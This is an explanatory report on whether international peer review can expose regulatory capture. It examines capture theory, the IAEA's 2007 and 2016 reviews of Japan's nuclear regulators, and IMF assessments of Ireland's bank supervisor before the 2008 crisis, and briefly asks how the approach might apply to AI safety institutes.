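# International peer review of national regulators as a check on capture

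## What is regulatory capture, and why ask foreign reviewers to look for it?

Regulatory capture is the repeated steering of a public body's decisions towards the interests of the industry it oversees and away from those of the public. Most checks on it are domestic, such as courts, parliaments, auditors and the press. Another possible check is international peer review, in which experts from other countries or an international organisation examine a national regulator against a shared standard and report what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs such reviews for nuclear safety regulators, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) assesses how countries supervise their banks, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, evaluates national measures against money laundering. It is less clear whether such reviews can expose a regulator that has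 grown too close to its industry, or whether they could expose the same problem in the government institutes that now test advanced AI models.

### What counts as capture

The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler. His 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" attacked the belief that governments regulate simply to correct market failures for everyone's good. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The typical case was a rule that kept new competitors out. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now treat the two as nearly the same thing. A later assessment in ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, lists five core weaknesses in the article. The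 first is that Stigler "overclaims", because in saying "as a rule" he asserted far more than he showed.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. It exists where regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. A single lapse does not qualify, nor does a rule that merely happens to be profitable for the industry. They argue that anyone alleging capture should supply a model of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, show that policy moved away from that interest, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

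One of Carpenter and Moss's examples shows why they are so demanding. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms no longer pressed for changes to a workplace standard on cotton dust once they had paid to comply with it. He inferred that they liked the cost it imposed on newcomers. He may have been right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing any American rule, or broad public support for the standard would also have kept the firms quiet.

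They concede that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases. A visiting review team would find the requirement almost impossible to meet, since companies rarely write such intentions down. The working definition at the head of this section therefore leaves out intent and requires only a pattern of repeated decisions in one direction. This increases the risk of mistaking bad luck or honest error for capture. The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests statutes as one possible gauge, and says that society has never settled on the measurements or red flags that would identify capture.

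Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. They also describe corrosive capture, in which firms get rules softened or enforcement relaxed. This differs from the capture Stigler described, in which regulation protects incumbent firms. Corrosive capture matters most for safety regulators, where the worry is usually that inspections are not carried out.

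### How an industry gets its way

Jobs and money are the most familiar route to capture. Carpenter and Moss recall a United States telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions and, just over a year later, became a vice president at a regulated company. They use the case to show that capture can be plausible but far from proven. In *Regulatory Capture*, Hempling (2014) treats bribes, threats to deny reappointment and promises of a later career as corruption rather than capture. The distinction matters to a prosecutor, but a reviewer who wants to know whether a regulator decides freely has reason to look at both.

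A regulator that depends on the industry for information can be captured without anyone acting in bad faith. If the only usable data on a reactor or a bank's loan book come from the regulated company, and the regulator lacks the staff to rework them, it tends to adopt the company's assumptions along with its figures.

Capture can also come from a shared outlook. In this form, called cultural capture, officials who deal with an industry every day come to think as it does, possibly without noticing. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the act behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The older such a commission got, he wrote, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as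 evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it is a prediction by an interested party and does not show what the commission went on to do.

Finally, a company can complain to the ministers or legislators who control the regulator's budget and appointments, or threaten legal and political retaliation. A regulator who would like to act may then decide that acting is not worth the conflict.

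This last route shows why independence needs two definitions. Formal independence is a regulator's legal separation from industry and ministers, through rules on appointment, dismissal, budget and powers. Actual independence is how far the regulator decides against industry or ministers in practice. Hempling, who advised American utility regulators, gives a small example under the heading "We'll lose our jobs". In one state, a major electric utility repeatedly resisted the agency's orders by claiming that federal law overrode them. He offers the case as an example of policymakers who feared they would lose their powers if they used them, a problem that someone who had read only the statute would have missed.

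### Why a government might leave it alone

One might expect a government to object when an industry takes over its regulator. There are at least three reasons why it may not.

A government may tolerate a captured regulator because it wants the industry to grow, for the sake of jobs, exports or national prestige, and strict regulation slows growth. Ministers also chose the regulator's head, set its budget and told the public that the system worked, so a finding of capture would reflect badly on them too. Olney saw that a commission could benefit the industry by satisfying the popular demand for supervision while the supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal". That can be convenient for a minister as well. In a technical field with few specialists, the ministry may simply not notice the capture, because it consults the same companies, consultants and professors as the regulator does, and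 they all say that nothing is wrong.

These are reasons to expect tolerance in some cases, but they do not show how common it is. Carpenter and Moss's volume looked closely at a range of mostly American agencies and found that capture was far from complete in each, and that many limits on industry influence were already at work.

Still, governments do not always seek outside criticism. Australia's foreign aid programme, though not a regulator, is an example. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Friendly pressure* (2026), no Australian government has commissioned an independent review of its aid since 2011, so peer review by other donor countries is the only regular external assessment of the programme as a whole.

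### What foreigners bring, and what they lack

A foreign reviewer usually has no career to make in the local industry and no local minister to please. She has also seen another country handle the same problem differently, which especially helps her notice an outlook that the regulator and the industry share. Comley (2007) was an Australian Treasury official and a former vice-chair of the committee that reviews economies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In *Peer review in the context of regional integration*, he argues that peer review may help most where powerful vested interests block a policy that serves the nation, because the public may trust an outside analysis more than a domestic one.

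Comley also sees weaknesses in international peer review. The reviewed country nearly always knows more than its reviewers. He says experts can debate inflation targets from a small set of data, but the regulation of infrastructure or network industries takes "a lot more homework", most of it based on information from the country under review. If the regulator itself relies on the industry's data, the reviewers receive the industry's account at second hand. Foreign reviewers may also lack standing. Comley reports a common argument that OECD reviews have less influence in larger countries, and says that an international review appears to carry little weight in American politics and may even backfire.

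Foreign reviewers may also share the regulator's outlook. Nuclear inspectors in two countries, for example, may have similar training, suppliers and habits of thought. The International Ombudsman Institute (2020), whose members handle citizens' complaints against public bodies, recommends peer review to them but warns that experts from outside the sector may sometimes notice more than peers do. It suggests mixed teams, such as the team of ombudsman colleagues and independent experts that reviewed Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman.

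Comley's most serious doubt is whether reviews can pressure a government. He argues that reviews that push a country to do what it does not want to do "rarely if ever" work, unless the policy is in the country's interest after all and the reviewers can convince it of that. If he is right, a review seems useless in the case that matters here, where a government is content with a captured regulator. But as Comley notes, the officials who face the reviewers may represent one ministry, with interests that differ from those of the legislature or another department. Even if the reviewers cannot convince the minister, their published findings can reach others who might, such as an opposition party, a court, or a frustrated official inside the regulator.

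### What peer review is, and how it varies

Pagani (2002), in *Peer Review as a Tool for Co-operation and Change*, described peer review as the "systematic examination and assessment of the performance of a state by other states". He wrote that its ultimate aim was to help the reviewed state improve its policy making, adopt best practices and comply with established standards. In this report, peer review means the examination of a country's regulator by examiners from other states, an international body or both.

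The OECD's *L'examen par les pairs* (2003), which draws on Pagani's work, sets out the usual sequence. The reviewed country assesses itself in some form and answers a questionnaire. The examiners and the organisation's permanent staff, the secretariat, then consult the country's officials, sometimes visit, and may talk to interest groups, academics and civil society. The secretariat drafts a report and in most cases shows it to the reviewed country, making changes it thinks justified, before the other members see it. A full meeting debates the draft and usually adopts it by consensus. The OECD regards undue influence by the reviewed country as the greatest threat to the credibility of the process, and says the country should not be able to veto any part of the final text. This is hard to reconcile with adoption by consensus, unless the rules exclude the reviewed country from it.

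Within this pattern reviews differ a good deal:

- Some countries ask for a review; others must accept one as a condition of membership or under a treaty, as with the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials. The OECD's *Handbook for Peer Reviews on Transparency and Exchange of Information on Request* (2023) even covers reviews of non-members, in a programme on sharing tax information.
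- The "peers" may do less than the name suggests. The OECD acknowledges that its secretariat usually does much of the work, and Comley saw the role of the lead examining countries shrink over time in his own committee.
- The OECD normally publishes its reports. Other forms of peer review can stay confidential, which protects frank discussion and also protects the government.
- Penalties are rare. In its 2011 review of Spain's aid programme, the OECD stated plainly that a country faces no sanctions if it ignores the recommendations.

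Reviews without penalties can still have effects. Devpolicy Blog's *Australia's aid under scrutiny* (2025) reports that, by the OECD's count, donor countries have fully or partly implemented 83% of the recommendations in aid reviews since 2014. The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because it comes from the OECD, which runs the reviews, and includes partial compliance. The OECD also agrees on the focus of each review with the member under review, which probably excludes some unwelcome subjects. The African Peer Review Mechanism, in which African states review one another's governance, is a less encouraging case. According to an analysis from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, its reviews identified the potential for electoral violence in Kenya and xenophobia in South Africa. The heads of state who received the findings mostly praised each other's achievements and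 applied no pressure to stop these dangers from growing into crises.

### Five conditions for exposing capture

Comley and the OECD both include mutual trust in their conditions for a successful review. That suits a review meant for learning, but exposing capture requires something else. The yardstick below is this report's own. It borrows from both lists, but no international body has adopted it.

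1. A standard on independence. The shared standard has to cover independence from industry and ministers, in practice as well as in law. If it covers only the law, a regulator with an excellent statute and timid habits will pass.
2. Access to evidence. Reviewers need inspection files, enforcement decisions and candid conversations with staff and outside critics. They may get a tour instead, with documents and interviewees that the host has selected.
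3. Reviewers with reason to speak plainly. Competence is not enough if the reviewers expect the country in front of them to review theirs next, or if they owe their own posts to governments that want no quarrel.
4. Publication. The findings must reach people outside the government, in words that still mean something. A ministry can defeat this by withholding the report, or more quietly by negotiating the draft until a serious criticism reads as encouragement.
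5. A consequence. Ignoring the report must cost something, whether a critical follow-up visit, a loss of standing, dearer credit or a bad day in parliament. Without that, a government can thank the reviewers and carry on.

Comley warns that sanctions may stop the free flow of information on which a review depends, so strengthening the fifth condition can weaken the second. Powers to demand documents would ease this problem, but states seldom grant them to foreigners.

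AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, would be an unusual place to apply the yardstick. Britain's began as the AI Safety Institute and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The American one, within the Department of Commerce, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since changed its name again. Most institutes test models by agreement with the companies that build them and have no regulatory power, so they cannot license a model, fine its developer or forbid its release. A reviewer would therefore have no lenient permits to look for, and would have to examine other decisions, such as which tests an institute runs and how much of the results it publishes.

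## What did the IAEA's review see in Japan before Fukushima?

In June 2007, ten senior nuclear regulators from nine countries spent six days examining the Japanese agency that oversaw nuclear power plants. They judged it effectively independent of the government body that promoted nuclear energy. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2012, the Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Both verdicts concern the same regulator, so the reviewers' observations can be compared with their conclusions.

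The review was part of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which the IAEA began offering in 2006 to replace several separate reviews. The introduction to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. A team that comes to learn and teach will probably behave differently from one looking for misconduct.

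### How a mission works

The IAEA sends a review team only when a country asks for one, and it agrees the scope with the government in advance. In 2007 Japan asked for a review of how it regulated nuclear power plants, excluding radiation protection. For a larger mission in 2016, it excluded, among other things, medical uses of radiation and the work then going on at the wrecked Fukushima plant.

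The regulator then assesses itself by answering a questionnaire based on the IAEA's safety standards, and sends the reviewers its laws, internal guides and other documents. In February 2007, an advance team of five spent four days in Tokyo checking Japan's self-assessment and choosing subjects for the main visit. Japanese officials had themselves proposed "effective independence of the regulatory body" as a subject.

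The advance party wanted the main team to have "sufficient contact with reality". To check what officials had told them, the reviewers were to meet local inspectors, plant operators, the relevant ministry, local governments and non-governmental organisations. The team and the regulator then discussed the list further and agreed on it. The team later recorded visits to the local inspectors, one TEPCO plant, several government bodies, a member of an advisory committee and two industry organisations, but none to a local government or non-governmental organisation.

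The main team came from the regulators of Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. André-Claude Lacoste, head of the French regulator, led the team, and IAEA staff coordinated its work. From Monday to Wednesday the reviewers split into two groups, heard presentations by Japanese officials and questioned them. On Thursday four of them went to TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to watch an inspection, while others held interviews in Tokyo. The Japanese regulator received the draft report at 12:30 on Friday and sent back comments. The two sides discussed the text on Saturday, and the mission closed that afternoon.

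Reviewers sort their findings into three grades. A recommendation calls for a change needed to meet the IAEA's standards, a suggestion proposes an improvement, and a good practice is something other countries might copy. The team quotes the passage of the standards on which each finding is based. The 2007 team made 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions, and listed 17 good practices. The IAEA warns readers not to compare countries by these totals, which is sensible because one recommendation can matter more than all the others combined.

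The government decides whether to publish the report. After the 2016 mission, the IAEA (2016) announced that Japan would receive the final report in about three months and planned to release it. Some years later, a follow-up mission may check what has changed, again at the country's request.

### Independent of whom?

In 2007, the standard on independence was the IAEA's GS-R-1. It required a regulator to be "effectively independent of organizations or bodies charged with the promotion of nuclear technologies" and of those responsible for nuclear facilities, so that it could judge and enforce without pressure from interests that might conflict with safety.

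GSR Part 1 replaced that document in 2010. Its Requirement 4 obliges governments to ensure that the regulator is "effectively independent in its safety related decision making" and functionally separate from any entity whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence its decisions.

Japan's regulatory arrangements looked awkward under such a test. The IAEA's later account, *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, traces their origins. In 1999 an accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. The science agency that regulated the plant had not assessed its hazards adequately or inspected it effectively. In 2001 a reorganisation of the whole government made a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) responsible for regulating nuclear power.

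NISA belonged to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which planned the country's energy supply and was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power. A five-member Nuclear Safety Commission outside METI rechecked NISA's licensing work and wrote the guides that NISA used to license plants.

The 2007 team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, in line with the standard. In support, it noted that the law obliged METI's minister to put safety before promotion when the two conflicted, and that the ministry had based its strategic plan on this priority. Its only request, graded as a suggestion, was that legislation might reflect NISA's independence more clearly in future.

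This verdict covers the energy agency but not the ministry above it, although the team had just described both as promoters of nuclear energy, and METI's minister signed the licences. The team supported the verdict only with a legal duty and a plan, and cited no occasion on which NISA had decided against the ministry's wishes. In its chapter on licensing, the team remarked that NISA and the bodies that checked its work had so far always reached consensus. It did not explore whether they had agreed on the merits every time or whether nobody had pressed an objection.

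### What the team praised and what it wanted changed

The executive summary was reassuring. The team's three main findings were that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, that NISA had played a major part in developing it, and that work was under way to improve relations among NISA, the industry and other interested parties. The team also commended Japan for revising its laws after incidents. It praised NISA's recruitment and training, its guidance to licence applicants and its inspectors' code of ethics, and called its programme for managing relations with companies and the public best practice.

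The IAEA team recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, and that NISA take the main responsibility for safety rules. It also found that the law let inspectors inspect only at certain times. Outside those times, inspections sometimes depended on what the team called a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that inspectors have the authority to inspect, interview staff and request documents whenever they chose. It also found that NISA's power to shut down a plant for poor operation, as opposed to faulty equipment, lacked a clear basis.

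One of the five matters that the team singled out for high priority was that NISA should foster relations with industry that are frank and open, yet formal and respectful. The team had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule operating organizations, rather than listening to them", so if anything, the reviewers worried that NISA was too hard on the companies. The five matters did not include inspectors' access or the power to shut down a plant, which are both central to whether a regulator can stand up to a company.

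They may have seen something real. A regulator can be overbearing about technical detail and still shrink from demanding expensive safety measures. The team recorded signs of the second problem too, but it asked for fairly little in response:

| What the team recorded in 2007 | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| NISA sat inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power | Suggestion: show NISA's independence more clearly in law |
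| Inspectors could inspect only at set times | Recommendation: give them authority to inspect at any time |
| No legal rules covered accidents beyond a plant's design limits, and companies prepared for them voluntarily | Suggestion: continue developing a systematic approach |
| Events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan | Recommendation: make sure that companies learn from them |
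| Companies had falsified data and, in some cases, planned cover-ups | Suggestion: encourage open reporting |

The team was impressed that METI had ordered an investigation across the whole energy industry once it learned of the cover-ups, and called this a most positive example of successful fact-finding. The praise was fair, but the team could also have asked why the regulator had not found out sooner.

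### What the parliamentary commission found

NAIIC's investigation was larger than the IAEA's review. It could demand documents by law, and it interviewed more than 1,100 people in about half a year. In its July 2012 report, NAIIC called the accident man-made and described a regulator captured by the industry it was supposed to control.

According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima site could cut off all electricity there. The plant was still unprepared in 2011. TEPCO had resisted new safety rules, using the electricity companies' federation to draw out negotiations, and the regulators had failed to take a firm position on the public's behalf. NAIIC also said that NISA's place inside METI had made the problem worse.

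Lacoste's 2007 team could hardly have learned in six days what NISA and TEPCO knew about tsunamis, unless somebody had volunteered it. But the team could learn much of the rest, and its report describes NISA's position within the ministry, the voluntary approach to severe accidents, the limits on inspectors and the falsified data. The team also interviewed the electricity companies' federation on the Thursday afternoon.

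The reviewers also knew how NISA was staffed. Some officials joined METI after university and spent their careers moving between its departments. Others came in mid-career, mostly from the private sector, including plant manufacturers and operators. The team treated the constant rotation as a threat to expertise. It did not discuss whether officials who expected to return to another part of METI would be reluctant to displease the ministry, or whether former industry staff might share the industry's outlook.

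The review team had plenty of clues about NISA's formal independence but little evidence about its actual independence. To get that evidence, it would have had to follow a few disputes between NISA and a company, or between NISA and METI, from start to finish. The advance party did ask for specific examples of how NISA dealt with METI and the energy agency, but it asked NISA to choose and present them.

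NAIIC had the advantage of knowing that the plant had failed. Reviewers who called NISA captured in 2007 would have been guessing from an organisation chart, and would not have met the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss propose. But they did not have to prove capture, because GS-R-1 required effective independence from bodies that promote nuclear power. The team could have written that a regulator inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power did not meet this requirement, or at least that the team had seen too little to say that NISA did.

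The IAEA's later history of the Japanese framework reports that the 2007 mission commended Japan for updating its laws, and that serious events continued after the reforms, including a 2004 pipe rupture at the Mihama plant that killed five workers. It does not assess whether NISA was captured or whether the 2007 team had judged it correctly.

### What Japan did with the advice

In January 2012, while NAIIC was still investigating, the IAEA conducted a narrower review of NISA. Five IAEA staff and three outside experts studied the safety assessments that NISA had required of existing reactors after the accident, which were similar to Europe's stress tests. The IAEA (2012) announced that NISA's instructions and review process were "generally consistent with IAEA Safety Standards".

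The review assessed a method, not NISA's independence, and a captured regulator can follow a sound procedure. But a member of the public could easily have read the announcement as general approval of NISA. By the end of September, NAIIC had published its report and NISA no longer existed.

Its successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), is attached to the environment ministry instead of METI. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent. After a five-year transitional period, its staff may not transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear energy. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016), these arrangements separated the regulator from the promoting ministries. The team, now 19 experts from 17 countries, also wrote that the NRA's openness and some of its regulatory actions suggested that it was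 independent in practice.

The team did not name those actions in its passage on independence, but a likely example appears elsewhere in its report. After a series of safety problems at the Monju fast reactor, the NRA had recommended that the science ministry find a new operator to replace the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a large state research body. A decision against such a powerful organisation is much better evidence of independence than a clause in a statute. But the same body also gives the NRA technical advice, and the team recorded a possible conflict of interest, along with the steps taken to limit it.

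The 2016 team made some of its sharpest observations by watching people work, which revealed what a presentation in Tokyo would not have. In a nuclear plant's control room, reviewers saw NRA inspectors check the status of certain indicators against a list while paying no attention to the numerous alarms going off and the operators busy around them.

The NRA had also inherited the old inspection law. Its inspectors had a legal right of free access only during prescribed inspections, and at other times they still depended on agreements with the companies. They could visit almost daily, but these visits counted as "assessments", not inspections. If an inspector noticed a problem during one, the commission or a senior manager had to approve an inspection before the NRA could impose a remedy.

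The team noted that the 2007 mission had already found this legal framework needlessly complex, and that the approach "remains essentially the same 9 years later". It recommended that the government simplify the law and give inspectors a formal right of access to all facilities at any time, which was in substance what the first team had asked for.

This time Japan acted on the recommendation. After an eight-day follow-up mission, the IAEA (2020) reported that the NRA had a new inspection programme and could carry out unannounced inspections at any time. The changes came some thirteen years after the original recommendation, and only after a nuclear disaster and the creation of a new regulator.

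It is hard to say how much the second review contributed. The NRA had already recognised the problem when the 2016 team arrived, but nobody had begun to draft a new law. The NRA wanted more power and needed the government and parliament to grant it, and the reviewers most likely strengthened its case. NISA's leaders may also have wanted more power in 2007, but the first team had left inspectors' access off its list of priorities, which would not have helped them.

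The advice on dealing with industry changed less. In 2020 the leader of the follow-up team, Ramzi Jammal of the Canadian regulator, encouraged the NRA to interact more substantively with nuclear companies and said frequent communication did not compromise its independence. This closely resembles what Lacoste's team told NISA, though Jammal may well be right about the NRA, which broadcasts some of its meetings with companies and posts summaries of others.

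### How the IRRS measures up

The IRRS comes closer to meeting the first condition than the other four. The IAEA has a written standard on independence that covers practice as well as law, and its reviewers must tie their findings to it. In 2007 the reviewers applied the standard weakly, accepting a legal duty and a ministry's plan as enough to meet it.

Reviewers receive many documents and can watch inspectors at work, which is more access than many visitors get. But the host writes the self-assessment, gives most of the presentations and has a say in whom the team meets. A longer visit would help, as would letting reviewers choose a few enforcement files themselves.

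The reviewers are well qualified, and seeing how badly Japan's inspection law served its inspectors required knowledge of inspection work. But nearly all of them are regulators judging other regulators, in a programme that exists for mutual learning, and they work for an agency whose mandate includes promoting nuclear energy. This may be one reason the 2007 report has such a gentle summary despite so much awkward detail, though nothing in the report proves that the reviewers' position softened their conclusions.

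Publication works better than one might expect. The government sees the draft first and decides whether to release the final text, yet the published 2007 report still included the "gentlemen's agreement" and the planned cover-ups. A journalist or opposition politician who read as far as the chapter on inspections would have found plenty to ask about, but the review team had given them no reason to be alarmed.

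The IRRS most clearly fails the fifth condition, that ignoring a recommendation has a consequence. Japan faced no penalty for leaving its inspectors without free access for years after a recommendation to grant it. Even a follow-up visit happens only if the country requests it.

IRRS teams review a regulator only at its government's invitation, so a government that is weakening its regulator can avoid review by not asking for one. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to overhaul the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions and told the commission to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. Supporters say the order corrects excessive caution, while critics fear for the commission's independence. An IRRS team would be well placed to examine both claims, but Washington would have to invite it.

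## Why did IMF assessments miss weak supervision before 2008?

The Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) is the IMF's review of a country's financial system and of the authorities that supervise it. The IMF and the World Bank set it up in 1999, after weaknesses in Thailand's banks helped start a crisis across East Asia. On paper it is tougher than an IAEA mission, because the assessors estimate how banks would fare in a bad recession and grade the supervisor against a list of principles.

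IMF assessments gave Ireland's bank supervisor full marks in 2000 and a favourable report in 2006. In September 2008 the Irish government had to guarantee nearly all the liabilities of its domestic banks, and two years later it needed an emergency loan from the IMF. Official inquiries then described a supervisor that had rarely stood up to the banks.

### How an assessment works

The IMF assesses advanced economies on its own and other countries jointly with the World Bank. A team usually combines IMF staff with outside experts. The peers who reviewed Irish banking supervision in 2000 came from the Bank of Italy and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator.

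IMF assessments include a stress test. The assessors imagine a shock, such as a steep fall in house prices, and estimate how many borrowers would stop paying and how much of each bad loan the bank would lose. They subtract the losses from the bank's capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses, and check whether the remainder meets the legal minimum. In a "top-down" test, the authorities or the IMF do the calculations from aggregate figures. In a "bottom-up" test, each bank applies the scenario to its own loans, which provides better data but lets the bank choose the model.

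The assessors also compare supervision with the Basel Core Principles, a standard written by a committee of bank supervisors from the main financial centres. In 2000 there were 25 principles, and assessors rated a supervisor on each, from compliant to non-compliant. The first required, among other things, that the supervisor have operational independence and adequate resources. The current version has a separate principle on independence and rules out interference by government or industry, so the FSAP has a written standard that covers capture.

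Before 2008, countries had considerable control over their assessments. *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (Goldsbrough 2006), an evaluation for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, explains that the FSAP was legally technical assistance, which the IMF provided at a member's request. The country's authorities received a confidential report. A summary, the Financial System Stability Assessment, went to the IMF's Executive Board, where directors represent the member countries. Governments could decline to publish even the summary, although investors might draw their own conclusions from a refusal. According to the IMF, publication of the supporting technical notes and the detailed grading is still voluntary.

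### Full marks in Dublin

In 2000, IMF assessors concluded that Ireland complied with all the Basel principles (*Reports on Observance of Standards and Codes*, 2001). They also judged that its Central Bank, which then supervised the banks, had "the necessary independence, staff and monetary resources" and a track record of successful supervision. The assessors started from a self-assessment by the Irish authorities, discussed it with them, and took their further comments before finishing.

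The assessors gave little evidence that the Central Bank was independent. Under the first principle, they described which laws empowered it, when the finance minister had a say in licences and takeovers, and who audited the accounts. Their only remark on that principle in the summary table is that European Union membership helped Ireland keep its laws up to date. They cited no occasion on which the Central Bank had overruled a bank or resisted a minister. Lacoste's team accepted similar evidence in Tokyo seven years later.

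The assessors did warn that the Central Bank might need to rely more on rules as banking became more complex. Ireland instead came to rely on them less. In 2003 a new body, the Financial Regulator, took over supervision within a reorganised central bank. It practised "principles-based" regulation, setting broad standards of good management and largely trusting well-run banks to keep themselves safe.

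An IMF team returned to Ireland for two weeks in March 2006 to update the assessment, late in one of the steepest property booms in the rich world. The team found "a high degree of observance" of the Basel principles and thought the main challenge was to maintain existing standards. It recommended better stress tests, more expertise, adequate staff and closer inspection of insurers. It also asked Ireland to consider giving the official in charge of financial firms' safety the same standing on the regulator's board as the head of consumer protection. That difference in standing might have prompted the team to question the regulator's priorities, but it described its recommendations as mainly enhancements to a robust system with no fundamental weaknesses. The IMF's *Public Information Notice* on Ireland records that the Executive Board welcomed the update and repeated its finding that the major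 lenders had adequate buffers.

### What the inquiries found in the files

In February 2010 the finance minister asked Patrick Honohan, the new governor of the Central Bank, to investigate what had gone wrong. Honohan was reporting on his own institution, but the decisions he examined were made before he arrived. His team had about four months and drew on the internal files and minutes, along with some 120 hours of interviews with officials and a few former bankers.

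*The Irish Banking Crisis* (Honohan, Donovan and colleagues, 2010), the resulting report, describes a supervisor very different from the one the IMF had graded. The regulator had no more than two people directly supervising each major bank. When these junior supervisors made intrusive demands, a bank could complain to their seniors, who could and did set the demands aside. The regulator twice tried to turn its principles into firmer requirements, first with a compliance statement that directors would have to sign, then with a corporate governance code. It dropped both after the industry lobbied against them, and the finance ministry had also expressed concerns about the first. In one important case, the regulator found serious weaknesses at a bank and corresponded about them for years without getting them fixed.

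Before 2008, the supervisor had never penalised a bank for breaking prudential rules, which are meant to keep banks solvent. In 2000, the IMF's assessors had listed the power to impose penalties among the supervisor's strengths.

A second inquiry's report, *Misjudging Risk* (Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland, 2011), found that the regulator knew of many problems at the two most reckless lenders, Anglo Irish Bank and Irish Nationwide. It had raised concerns about how Irish Nationwide was run, sent Anglo a long list of faults, and increased the minimum capital required of both. None of this made either bank prudent enough. Outsiders saw the banks carry on as before, and the commission thought they may have assumed the regulator was broadly content. Other banks then copied Anglo.

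Honohan and colleagues say only that the deference they found "might have partly constituted" capture. They report that the regulator's managers denied ever practising "light touch" regulation, but that presentations meant to attract international financial business had described the Irish approach as user-friendly. *Tuarascáil ón gComhchoiste Fiosrúcháin* (2016), the report of an inquiry by a joint committee of the Irish parliament, however, called the approach "light touch" and non-intrusive.

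The other explanation is honest error. The Commission of Investigation into the Banking Sector in Ireland put more weight on groupthink, a shared conviction that nobody tests, and on the fear of losing a job or a reputation by dissenting. Honohan's team likewise found that supervisory staff never believed any bank was in serious difficulty. An official who thinks a bank is sound has an innocent reason not to confront it. Honest error explains much of what happened, but it less easily explains why senior officials withdrew demands after a bank complained, or why the two reforms were dropped after lobbying. Those decisions all favored the industry, and the public later paid for weak supervision, so at least partial capture seems plausible.

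The IMF's team needed only to ask how often the regulator had punished a bank and publish the answer.

### Why the stress tests reassured everyone

Donovan (2016), in *The IMF's Role in Ireland*, reconstructed the IMF's side of events for its Independent Evaluation Office. He was a former IMF official and had also worked on Honohan's inquiry, so he knew both institutions well. That familiarity may have made him less impartial, but he is still fairly critical of the 2006 update.

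The banks ran the stress tests in consultation with IMF staff. The staff asked for detailed supervisory data but did not get it, and they had no chance to discuss the bottom-up results with the banks while in Dublin. They nevertheless concluded in their report that the banks could withstand severe shocks, and that existing capital would absorb the loss if house prices fell by 40% and the share of bad mortgages rose from 0.45% to 5%.

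The analysis did not link the 40% price fall to the 5%. The staff later explained that the price fall was only an illustration. House prices actually fell by about 51%, and bad loans of all kinds peaked at almost a quarter of bank lending. The tests also left out commercial property loans, which did even more than household mortgages to ruin the banks.

Averages also obscured the weakness of individual banks. Honohan and colleagues found figures that the Irish authorities had prepared for private discussions with the banks in late 2006, some months after the IMF's visit. If slightly more than 5% of loans had gone bad and the banks had lost half the value of each bad loan, four of the twelve banks covered would have fallen below the legal minimum for capital. If they had lost three-quarters, nine would have. The central bank's published stability report for that year did not mention these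 results.

The IMF relied on tests run by the banks and on the Irish central bank's own expectation of a "soft landing" for house prices. Irish officials in turn relied on the IMF. Honohan's team thought the IMF's 2006 update would have been enough to quiet any doubts inside the central bank, where only a few board members were raising concerns vigorously. Several officials later told Donovan how comforting they had found it. The review probably did some harm, because doubters also had to argue against the IMF, whose confidence came largely from the people they doubted.

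### What the IMF's staff said afterwards

The staff Donovan interviewed accepted many of the criticisms. They attributed the neglect of commercial property partly to a lack of data, and said similar gaps had kept them from testing the banks' models properly. They may also have had too few people to understand how the regulator worked from day to day. Donovan adds that nobody could have foreseen the worldwide collapse in interbank lending, and that staff could learn only a limited amount in two weeks in Dublin.

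These are reasonable excuses for missing a fact but weaker ones for a confident tone, since a team that doesn't get the data it asked for can say so in its report. Staff also told Donovan that they should have stated their view that the central bank and the regulator were both significantly under-resourced. They had apparently noticed the problem, but the report addressed it only with a recommendation to "ensure adequate staff resources".

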